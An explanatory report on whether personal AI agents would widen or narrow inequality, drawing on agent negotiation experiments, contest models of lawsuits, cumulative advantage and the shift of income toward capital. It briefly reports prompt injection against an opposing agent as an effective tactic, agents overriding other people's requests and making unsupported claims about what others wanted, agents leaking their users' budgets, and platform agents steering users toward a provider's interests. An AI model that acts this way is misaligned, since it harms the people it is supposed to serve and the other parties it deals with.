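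Ben's advantage would be smaller if extra compute added less and less to the quality of his case. If the quality of each side's case rose with the fourth root of its compute, Ben's fivefold advantage in compute would make his case only about 1.5 times as strong, and his chance of winning would fall to 60%. So a cheaper agent could be nearly good enough even in a contest, provided the returns to compute diminish steeply. They probably do in a simple dispute that depends on one clear document, but they may not in a large commercial lawsuit, where there is always another precedent to check. Experiments can directly measure how much people lose by bargaining through a weaker agent.

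The argument is also weaker for work with no natural end, such as designing a product, looking for investments or running a company. A better agent can keep finding improvements, and the person who owns the result keeps the gains. Zuckerberg himself writes that the number of valuable things superintelligence can invent for people is "unlimited". If he's right, more compute will always help with this kind of work, and people who can afford more will keep getting better results.

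Some tasks have a fixed goal but serious consequences if the agent fails. An agent that misreads one lease in a hundred is good enough for comparing apartments but perhaps not for signing a lease. A premium agent that checks each clause several times may be worth its price for these tasks, but the people least able to afford it may also be the least able to recover from a mistake. Most people rarely face such tasks, so a cheap plan that included a few hours a year with a much stronger model could remove much of this disadvantage.

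Zuckerberg writes that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He is explaining why AI companies compete so hard, and customers may prefer a newer model without needing it. But if a two-month lead matters as much to a business or a litigant, a free agent that is always a year behind the best one would be good enough to get a refund but not to fight a lawsuit.

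## What happens when agents bargain and compete with each other

An agent seeking a refund mostly has to deal with a store's written policy, but an agent trying to sell a car or win a lawsuit has to deal with someone who wants the opposite result and may have a better agent. Researchers have begun to measure how much worse people do when they have the weaker agent, mostly by having agents haggle over prices.

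### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the AI company held for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. Afterwards, people brought in the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

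Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about the different models, or which market would lead to real exchanges. That market was one of the two all-Opus ones, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

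In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did, a large difference given that the average person took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

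People did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides and 1 and 7 were unfair to one side or the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic showed them what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

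This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. With 28 people, the survey could have missed a fairly strong preference for Opus. If the fairness scale ran from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", the ratings of Haiku users who lost as buyers and those who lost as sellers would have canceled out in the average. But these participants saw four versions of their own results side by side. Someone whose agent sells a bike in real life sees one price and is even less likely to notice that a better agent would have got more, and people who don't notice have little reason to pay for a better agent.

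The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. One asked his agent to come across as "nice and not a haggler". Agents bargaining with strangers might push harder, which could widen the gap between models. But the price comparison covers only completed deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, some of its price advantage came from that rather than from haggling.

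### Buyers and sellers with mismatched agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

To estimate the cost of a mismatch, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones. They then compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing:

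| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | Same |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

On average, sellers with a weak agent earned 9.5% less. Zhu and colleagues call this a fall in profit, but they calculated it from the prices buyers paid, so the actual fall in profit would be larger. Suppose a dealer buys something for $80 and would normally sell it for $100. A price 9.5% lower cuts the dealer's profit by almost half, from $20 to $10.50.

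Buyers with a weak agent lost less, at 2%, or $600 on a $30,000 car. The seller's model generally affected the outcome more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Most people dealing with a business are buyers, so a weak agent may not cost them much, and a better one may not save them much either. But a person negotiating a salary is the seller. If the seller's agent matters more there too, which the experiment did not test, a weak agent could cost that person much more.

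Some of the weaker models also exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Another failure mainly hurt users with more money, because agents with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price sooner, and some told the seller their budget and ended up paying more than the retail price.

Free agents now run on far better models than GPT-3.5, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a weaker agent costs its user today. But better models still bargain differently from one another. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own cost when selling, while other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to close most deals while still getting a large share of the gains. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained for 7.07 rounds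 on average and did well, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash settled after an average of 5.72 rounds and got less.

These are only correlations, but opening high and waiting longer don't seem to require an enormous model. A company could probably train a cheap agent to do both. The advantage might not last, though, because buyers could learn to ignore high opening offers once every seller made them.

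A cheap agent could also gain a lot by not revealing the worst terms its user would accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as getting a refund or negotiating a medical bill, against an opponent that followed a fixed script. A simple agent that followed written rules captured 70% of the possible gain on average. With one added sentence revealing its user's limit, the same agent captured nothing, because the script then offered exactly those terms. Today's AI opponents are less harsh than this script and often fail to exploit such a disclosure. But disclosure was common among the 17 models tested that anyone can download, occurring in 2% to 80% of negotiations depending on the model.

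### Whether the model or the person matters more

Some participants in Project Deal told Claude to bargain hard, and others told it to be friendly. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also didn't significantly change the chance of selling an item or the price buyers paid.

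Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found nearly the opposite. Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, earned a bonus for getting a larger share, and could test their instructions in as many practice negotiations as they liked.

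When people had AI agents haggle for them, their results varied at least as much as those of people who haggled for themselves. According to Bronevetsky's *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, the identity of the person who wrote the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation. The wording of the instructions accounted for 63%, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience for 17%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Changing the AI model made little difference.

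*Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it may become a new source of inequality. This skill may favor different people from those who do well now. The gap between men's and women's results in person reversed when they bargained through agents, so agents did not simply pass on people's existing bargaining advantages.

The conflict with Project Deal is probably due in part to who wrote the strategy. Anthropic had Claude interview each person briefly and turned the interview into instructions, which probably gave everybody a reasonably competent negotiator. Imas and colleagues left people to write the whole strategy themselves, and Bronevetsky notes that poor instructions tended to set rigid limits, such as a strict minimum price. Even a better model will miss the deal if it obeys a bad limit. Anthropic also compared its strongest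 model with its smallest, and a comparison between more similar models would show a smaller effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, supports the view that the model matters more when the company supplies the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

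If this explanation is right, a provider can reduce the inequality that comes from writing instructions by interviewing users and writing the instructions for them. This resembles the roadmap that helped beginners in Anand and Idan's study. But model quality would then account for a larger share of the remaining gap, and people can buy a better model.

After a five-minute interview, an agent in Project Swap correctly predicted which of two books its user preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about people, rather than because they traded badly. An agent with access to years of its user's email would have more information, so people who share more with their agents may get better deals.

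Skill can also include manipulating the other side's agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) is based on a tournament in which people competed to write instructions for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that prompt injection, slipping commands into a message so that the other side's agent obeys them, could be highly effective. A company with a security team is better able to use this tactic and defend against it than someone selling a bike.

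### Deals that leave both sides better off

The person with the weaker agent can lose the haggling and still gain from the deal. Suppose Ana would sell her old bike for as little as $20 and Ben would pay as much as $70. With the two prices from Project Deal, the gains would be:

| | Price | Ana gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, and Ana never lists the bike | None | $0 | $0 |
| Ana has a weak agent | $38 | $18 | $32 |
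| Ana has a strong agent | $65 | $45 | $5 |

Ana ends up $27 worse off with a weak agent than with a strong one, but $18 better off than with no agent. If listing things used to be too much trouble, she might now make ten such sales a year. The best case for giving everyone a cheap agent is that agents make deals people would otherwise miss, even if some agents are weaker than others. Nearly half of the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for a similar service.

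Agents could also help businesses reach deals that were not worth anyone's time before. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that large firms have many suppliers with whom individual negotiation would cost more than it gained, and that agents could handle these negotiations. According to a press release from MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers. A small supplier might, for example, accept a lower price in return for faster payment, which could suit both sides. But the large firm's agent could use the conversation to find out the lowest price each supplier would accept.

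Consumers could face the same problem. When a store charges everyone the same price, customers who are bad at haggling pay no more than anyone else. Haggling with every customer used to be too expensive for most stores, but agents could make it cheap. If stores then replaced fixed prices with negotiated ones, people with weak agents would pay more than their neighbors for the same goods and be worse off than if nobody had an agent.

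Deals can also fail when nobody is trying to beat anyone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated groups of people who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about what others wanted.

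Some simple fixes helped. When agents shared a budget, naming a leader and clearly stating the priorities improved the results. Food orders went better when agents were stopped from ordering before they had read their messages. These problems may fade as developers train agents to work with other people's agents, but for now they count against the assumption that giving each person a good agent produces a good result for everyone. The obvious alternative, a single agent that serves everyone, would give a lot of power to whoever controls it, which is what Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

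### Contests that only one side can win

In some conflicts, no bargain would leave both sides better off than they are now. If two people apply for one job, one of them will not get it, however good their agents are. The formula from the earlier lawsuit example, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, also applies here. If Ana's effort is *a* and Ben's is *b*, Ana's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Effort means the amount of useful work done for each side, whether by a person or an agent.

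Suppose Ana's effort is 1 and Ben's is 4:

| What the agents do | Ana's effort | Ben's effort | Ana's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no agents) | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Add 10 to each | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| Multiply each by 10 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Add 10 to each, and Ben buys 40 more | 11 | 54 | 17% |

A free agent that does the same useful work for everyone almost removes Ben's advantage. An agent that multiplies what people already do makes both sides far more capable but does not change the odds. If Ben can buy enough extra agents, Ana ends up slightly worse off than before agents existed.

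To get his 80% chance back, Ben would have to buy enough agent work to have four times as much as Ana, the same ratio as their original efforts. This is true however good the free agent becomes. If it adds 1,000 to Ana's effort, Ben needs agents that add 4,000 to his.

Money may not buy that much of an advantage. Muse's $100 plan includes 30 times as many tokens as the free version. If useful work rises only with the fourth root of the tokens, as we assumed in the earlier lawsuit example, 30 times the tokens does about 2.3 times the work. Ana's effort would then be 11 and Ben's about 27, and she would win 29% of the time, compared with 44% if their agents were equal and the 20% she started with. So the result depends heavily on how quickly the returns to compute diminish, and on whether Ana's opponent is limited to a consumer plan, which a large company isn't.

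Each side's effort is fixed in the table, but people can decide how much to spend on winning. Suppose Ana says Ben owes her $8,000, and each unit of effort costs her four times what it costs him, perhaps because he has a legal department. If each spends the amount that gives them the best expected result, Ana will win 20% of the time, and each will spend $1,280.

More generally, let *V* be the amount in dispute, and let a unit of effort cost Ana *c* and Ben *d*. Each side does best by adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to their expected winnings. When both do this, Ana's chance of winning is *d*/(*c* + *d*), and each side spends *Vcd*/(*c* + *d*)². If agents cut both *c* and *d* to a tenth, Ana's chance and each side's spending stay the same.

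If agents instead make effort equally cheap for both, Ana's chance rises to 50%, but each side now spends $2,000 because an even contest gives both a stronger reason to spend. After subtracting her spending, Ana can expect $2,000, up from $320. She gains from equality even though the two sides together spend half the amount in dispute on arguing about it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that economies run by agents could worsen inequality and considers auctions designed to allocate resources fairly. In a single contest, a simpler remedy would be a rule that gives both sides the same agent.

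### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg's lawyer example is about fairness, so a good test has to account for who deserves to win. Suppose the evidence favors Ana so strongly that each unit of her effort counts as much as three of Ben's. With equal effort she would win 75% of the time, which we can treat as the fair result. If she puts in 1 unit and Ben puts in 4, her chance is only 43%. If agents add 10 units to each side, it rises to 70%. If Ben then buys 40 more, it falls to 38%.

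Zuckerberg is right that equal agents could make courts fairer, but only if the agents do most of the legal work and neither side can add much of its own.

The example best fits people who now have no help. In the United States, many tenants facing eviction and people sued over a debt have no lawyer, while the landlord or lender does. Someone who never responds to a lawsuit will usually lose automatically, however good their case is, and the formula likewise gives zero effort a zero chance of winning. An agent that explained the papers, found the receipt and prepared a reply before the deadline could raise Ana's effort from 0 to 1. With the evidence on her side, her chance of winning against Ben's effort of 4 would then rise from zero to 43%.

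Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could offer ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, consultants and brokers. For example, agents could compare standard contracts or challenge unfair charges. Pattison and colleagues think this could shift power from companies toward individuals, but they do not measure the effect.

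The richer side's money also matters less in small disputes. If $300 is at stake, the formula implies that neither side should spend more than $75, even if one is a billionaire. Disputes over a refund or a withheld deposit may therefore be fairly equal once both sides have competent agents.

The limit is weaker when one side has many similar cases. A landlord with 1,000 identical leases could spend $50,000 on finding the best argument, which is only $50 per case. A single tenant could never justify spending that much, but the company behind a free agent could, because it can spread the cost of making the agent good at tenancy law over millions of users. Tenants with the same complaint could also act together, and Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could help people find common grievances. But a provider might not invest in helping tenants sue, particularly if landlords are better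 customers.

Other problems would remain even if everyone had the same agent. In most American courts, only a licensed lawyer may represent somebody else, so Ana would still have to speak for herself at a hearing. She would also have to catch the agent's mistakes, because courts have penalized both lawyers and people without lawyers for citing cases that an AI made up. Ana may be able to check only that a case exists, while Ben's lawyer can also check whether it supports his argument.

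Courts also have limited capacity. More people will probably sue if agents make it cheap, including people with good claims who would once have given up. Landlords and debt collectors can use agents to file more claims too. A court that can decide 1,000 cases a year but receives 1,500 adds half a year to its backlog every year. Longer documents would add to the delay, and the formula gives both sides a reason to write them. Delay tends to favor whoever already has the money or can afford to wait. An insurer can wait two years for a decision more easily than someone with an unpaid hospital bill. A court could use AI to read the filings faster, but then people would have to trust the court's AI as well as their own.

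Two good agents might avoid much of this by settling. In the $8,000 dispute with even odds, going to court costs Ana and Ben $2,000 each. If Ben paid Ana $4,000 instead, both would be $2,000 better off on average than if they fought, so a lawsuit isn't purely a contest. Agents that could predict the court's decision might reach such a deal in minutes.

But what people will accept in a settlement depends on what they expect to get in court. When effort cost Ana four times as much as it cost Ben, she could expect only $320 from a trial, and Ben could expect to lose $2,880, including his costs. Any settlement between those amounts would be better for both of them than a trial, and the middle of the range is $1,600. If effort cost them both the same, the middle would be $4,000. A stronger agent would therefore help Ben both by lowering what Ana could expect from a trial and by haggling for a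 settlement near the bottom of the range.

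## How early advantages grow

When a stronger agent wins Ben a better settlement, he can spend the extra money on more agents and start his next dispute further ahead. If this keeps happening, a small advantage could become real power over other people. But many early leads disappear, so it matters what keeps one growing.

### Cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton observed that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do comparable work, the famous one usually gets more of the credit. Credit attracts money and talented colleagues, which lead to more good work and more credit. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more.

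Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich reviewed later research in *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality* (2006). In the strict sense of "cumulative advantage", what people already have affects how much more they gain. Researchers also use the term more loosely when members of one group keep gaining faster than others, regardless of how much each person already has.

Both could happen with agents. If Ben's agents earn more because he bought extra compute with last year's profits, his advantage is cumulative in the strict sense. If his agents earn more because they work best in his native language, he would keep gaining faster than Ana even if he and Ana had the same amount of money.

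Suppose Ana and Ben each invest $10,000 and reinvest everything they earn. Ana's money grows at 4% a year and Ben's at 7%. After 20 years, she has 2.19 times what she started with and he has 3.87 times, so he has 1.77 times as much as she does. The table compares this with two cases in which Ben's return changes:

| Ben's return | Ana after 20 years | Ben after 20 years | Ratio after 20 years | Ratio after 40 years |
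|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 7% | $21,900 | $38,700 | 1.77 | 3.12 |
| Rises by 1 point each time his money doubles | $21,900 | $42,100 | 1.92 | 5.73 |
| Falls steadily to 4% over ten years | $21,900 | $25,600 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

A return that rises with wealth makes little difference at first, because Ben's money takes 11 years to double, but over 40 years it makes the ratio almost twice as large. If his return falls to 4% as others catch up, the ratio stops growing at 1.17, although the dollar gap still grows from about $3,700 after 20 years to $8,200 after 40.

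### Spending profits on more agents

If an agent earns more than it costs, its owner can use the profit to pay for another, and keep adding agents until the next one would cost more than it earned. Suppose each agent costs $20 a month, and *n* agents together bring in $200 × √*n*. One agent brings in $200 and 25 bring in $1,000. The 25th adds just over $20 and the 26th would add just under $20, so it makes sense to stop at 25. If Ana starts with one agent and Ben with ten, Ben reaches 25 sooner, but Ana soon catches up.

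If each agent instead brought in $30 no matter how many there were, Ana and Ben could each increase their number of agents by half every month. Ben would always have ten times as many as Ana, and the difference in number would also grow by half every month. The ratio would grow only if he got a better return on each dollar than she did.

Large investors often earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Piketty attributes this to larger funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Small investors also can't easily buy shares in private companies, whose share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

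Agents could narrow this difference by giving small savers good advice or helping them pool their money. But Trammell and Patel expect people to buy the best AI advice they can afford, so richer investors could still get better advice.

Diminishing returns also limit Ana more than they limit a large company. When another agent would add little to one of its businesses, the company can use that agent in a different one.

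### Practice, data and early entry

People who use agents a lot may learn which tasks to hand over and how to spot mistakes. Better results then encourage them to use agents more. The evidence for this loop is thin. Extra study time didn't help the beginners in Anand and Idan's experiment, and unlimited practice didn't even out results among people negotiating over a used car. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether early users stay ahead.

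Any lead people gain from practice will probably fade. Sharp and colleagues suggest that technical skill may matter less as people become able to delegate complex tasks in ordinary language. They point out that ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, and far more widely than earlier, more technical AI tools. Tricks that users learned for one model can also become unnecessary with the next.

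A lead built on data could last longer. When a company's agents handle complaints, the company can record which answers worked and use that record to improve the agents. Better agents attract more customers, who provide more data. Sharp and colleagues warn that smaller rivals may be unable to keep up.

With personal agents, this loop mainly benefits the provider. If Ana corrects her agent's reading of a lease, the provider may be able to use the correction to improve everyone's agent. That would make users more equal, because beginners would benefit from experienced users' corrections, but it would also make the provider harder to compete with. The provider's advantage should shrink once it has plenty of data, since additional similar corrections add little. AI developers can also use their models to speed up their research, which could keep them ahead for longer.

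Early entry matters most in markets where customers prefer whatever is already popular. The first seller to join an online marketplace collects reviews, which lead to a higher position in search results, more sales and more reviews. Customers may never notice a later seller with an equally good product.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts created an artificial music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and chose which to download. Some were split into eight separate groups and could see how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. When people could see these counts, the most popular songs got a larger share of the downloads. Different songs also became hits in different groups, so quality explained only part of their success. The best songs rarely did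 badly, but a moderately good song could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

Agents could strengthen this effect if they rely on ratings and all recommend the same few sellers. They could also weaken it, because an agent can read hundreds of listings, including those on pages that few people reach.

### Imitation and new firms

Ben's lead will shrink if other people can copy what he does. If his agents find a profitable product, Ana's can study it and offer something similar. Patents, secret data and loyal customers slow imitation, but agents may speed it up by doing much of the copying.

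His equipment will also lose value as AI improves. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the faster AI improves, the sooner the previous year's AI becomes obsolete. Ben would have to keep spending just to stay ahead, while Ana could wait and buy the same ability for less. Waiting helps her less if he has already used his early lead to win customers who won't leave.

Cheap agents could also help people with little capital start firms. According to Sharp and colleagues, a startup could use agents to run operations that once required many skilled employees. Fast internet in Africa seems to have helped new companies in a similar way.

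Data on business formation can't yet show whether AI has helped small firms compete with larger ones. The US Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023, but almost all of the increase came by 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most applications also never lead to a business with employees. Better evidence would be firms with little starting capital surviving longer and taking customers from larger rivals.

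Even if many new firms succeed, their founders might not get rich. Suppose Ana pays $20 a month for an agent that does a local shop's bookkeeping, and she charges the shop $200. If everyone has a similar agent, competitors will undercut her until the price is close to $20. The shop will then save about $180 a month, but Ana will earn almost nothing. She would keep earning only if she had something her competitors lacked, such as the shop owner's trust. If compute were scarce, its owners could charge more for it and keep some of the savings.

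When many people have the same ability, customers gain most from it, and the highest incomes go to the owners of whatever remains scarce.

### When capital can do the work

Most people's income comes from wages, so agents may affect inequality most through jobs. Economists divide income into what workers earn from labor, as wages and benefits, and what owners earn from capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. Piketty argued that the gap between rich and poor tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which AI and robots can do all the work.

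In the past, they argue, capital needed workers. A third hammer is little use to somebody with two hands. As owners accumulated more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited how unequal incomes became. If robots can use the hammers and build more robots, this limit disappears. Owners can keep adding machines without attracting workers, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

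Ownership is far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About 25% of Americans have debts that equal or exceed their assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation.

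Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for US income would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return. The highest they found for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If richer investors earned higher returns, the US coefficient would rise further.

Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but disputes that it would reach 100%. That would require machines to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital to grow without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if new machines always earned enough to cover their loss of value and persuade people to keep saving. If land, energy or anything else limits what another machine can add, capital stops growing. Its share might then settle at 60% or 70%, compared with a historical 30% to 40%.

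This is a strong objection to the most extreme prediction, but only partly reassuring about power. If capital's share rose from 35% to 70%, labor's share would fall by more than half.

People might also keep paying for work because a human does it. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, uses the example of concerts to show that even a mild preference for human performers could matter a great deal. In one of his examples, well-being is 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)), where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the amount of human-made goods per person, so machine-made goods can eventually contribute ten times as much as human-made ones.

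If prices reflect the value of one more unit and *L* stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly everything on concerts.

Trammell still thinks labor's share will probably approach zero. Other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce, and people may always want more machine-made services, such as legal work, that help them win contests. Concerts also take time, which people might prefer to spend on better entertainment made by machines. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of economic output, so they would have to grow enormously to replace the wages people earn elsewhere.

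The economist Paul Krugman has also become more skeptical of the extreme scenarios for capital and labor, and more worried about how AI will affect the rewards for traditional skills.

### Pay as a share of income in 2026

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that income could shift toward capital even if AI makes wages more equal (Leigh, 2026). He accepts the evidence that AI helps less experienced workers most. But when AI takes over a worker's task, some of the income from it moves to the owners of capital, who tend to be richer. Leigh cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and those returns then compound.

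Suppose Ana earns $40,000 in wages, while Ben earns $80,000 in wages and $20,000 from investments. AI then raises Ana's wages to $50,000 and Ben's investment income to $50,000. Ben's wages are now 1.6 times Ana's, down from 2 times, but his total income is 2.6 times hers, up from 2.5 times.

Leigh also warns that a few AI companies could become like toll roads, collecting a payment whenever other businesses use their models. How much they can charge will depend on competition. If many companies offer similar models, most of the savings should go to their customers, as they did with Ana's bookkeeping.

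In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

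This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that a related measure stayed around 63% through the late 20th century and has been falling since the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT. They find that the decline since the pandemic resembles those in earlier business cycles and happened within industries, not because the economy shifted toward industries that pay out less in wages. They didn't test whether AI contributed.

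The economists Owen Zidar, Eric Zwick and colleagues attribute about a third of the long decline to business owners who lower their taxes by taking as profit what would once have counted as pay. Similarly, if people left their jobs to run one-person businesses with agents, their earnings would no longer count as employee pay, and the share could fall because agents were helping people become independent.

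Workers' pay can also rise while their share of output falls. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.0%, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Hourly pay and benefits still rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%, and owners gained more than workers did.

### Losing the power to withhold work

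Workers can influence an employer by refusing to work, and governments need people who earn enough to pay taxes. If agents do the work, people may lose this bargaining power along with their wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such an economy to those of countries that depend on oil or minerals. In most countries, governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to build them, and many resource-rich countries have stayed poor or become less democratic.

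Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives, but stronger, because it would also replace soldiers and officials and would never run out. Governments would get their money from AI companies, and companies would have no reason to compete for staff. Keeping some jobs for humans wouldn't solve this, because even if parents wanted a human teacher, the government would have less reason to pay for the school.

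A personal agent does not restore the leverage workers had from being able to withhold their work. If a company can replace its staff with its own agents, a strike does it little harm, even if the strikers have agents too. Agents could help people earn a living in other ways, but those people would then face the competition that drove down the price of Ana's bookkeeping.

Some resource-rich countries have improved their people's lives much more than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists attribute Oman's welfare spending partly to its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would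 prompt such spending again, because AI surveillance and drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Norway is a better precedent. It has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a national fund, over $300,000 per person, and its people live well. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

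Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy could survive without workers' economic power. People can also get power from their ability to cause harm, which may remain widespread. They also think sharing income would become easier, since a government could tax the owners of machines heavily without discouraging anyone from working. The main difficulty would be that owners can move their investments to countries with lower taxes.

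It is dangerous for people to rely on their ability to cause harm, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance to remove that ability. Norway's experience suggests that political institutions can protect people's interests instead, provided those institutions are strong before the oil money arrives. People therefore have more influence over who will own the machines while employers and governments still depend on their work than they will afterward.

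## Whose interests a personal agent serves

Most people will use a personal agent through an account with a provider, the company that runs the model and the service around it, rather than on a machine they own. An agent that finds Ana a cheaper flight makes her better off, but it may also give the provider more influence over what she buys, reads and believes. Much depends on the agent's loyalty, the degree to which it serves her interests rather than those of its provider or the other party to a deal.

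### How a helpful agent can strengthen its provider

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most agents to come from platforms. These are companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta that stand between users and the sellers, publishers or friends they want to reach. Platforms already have the customers and the data, and they need to recover large investments in AI. Kapoor and colleagues call agents that serve such a company's interests "platform agents". They base their argument on how platforms have behaved so far and do not measure how agents behave.

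When Ana searches a store herself, she can scroll past the sponsored results. If her agent buys headphones for her, she never sees the alternatives. The provider could make the agent favor its own products, or those of sellers who advertise or pay a commission. Suppose this costs users an average of $2 per purchase. If 10 million users each make 50 purchases a year, they lose $1 billion a year in total, but each user loses only $2 at a time and will probably never notice.

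Defaults can have a similar effect. When a user hasn't named a store, payment service or news source, the agent has to pick one, and whoever sets the defaults decides where a lot of business goes. News may matter most. People now get their news from several apps and websites, but if an agent reads everything for them, its provider can influence which stories they hear about and how the agent presents those stories.

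Access to private data makes this influence more precise. Online advertisers mostly rely on statistical guesses about large groups, and very few people click on any given ad. An agent with access to years of Ana's email might detect that she spends more when she is unhappy, or that she is worried about her health. Kapoor and colleagues fear that a company with this information could manipulate individuals far more effectively than advertisers do now.

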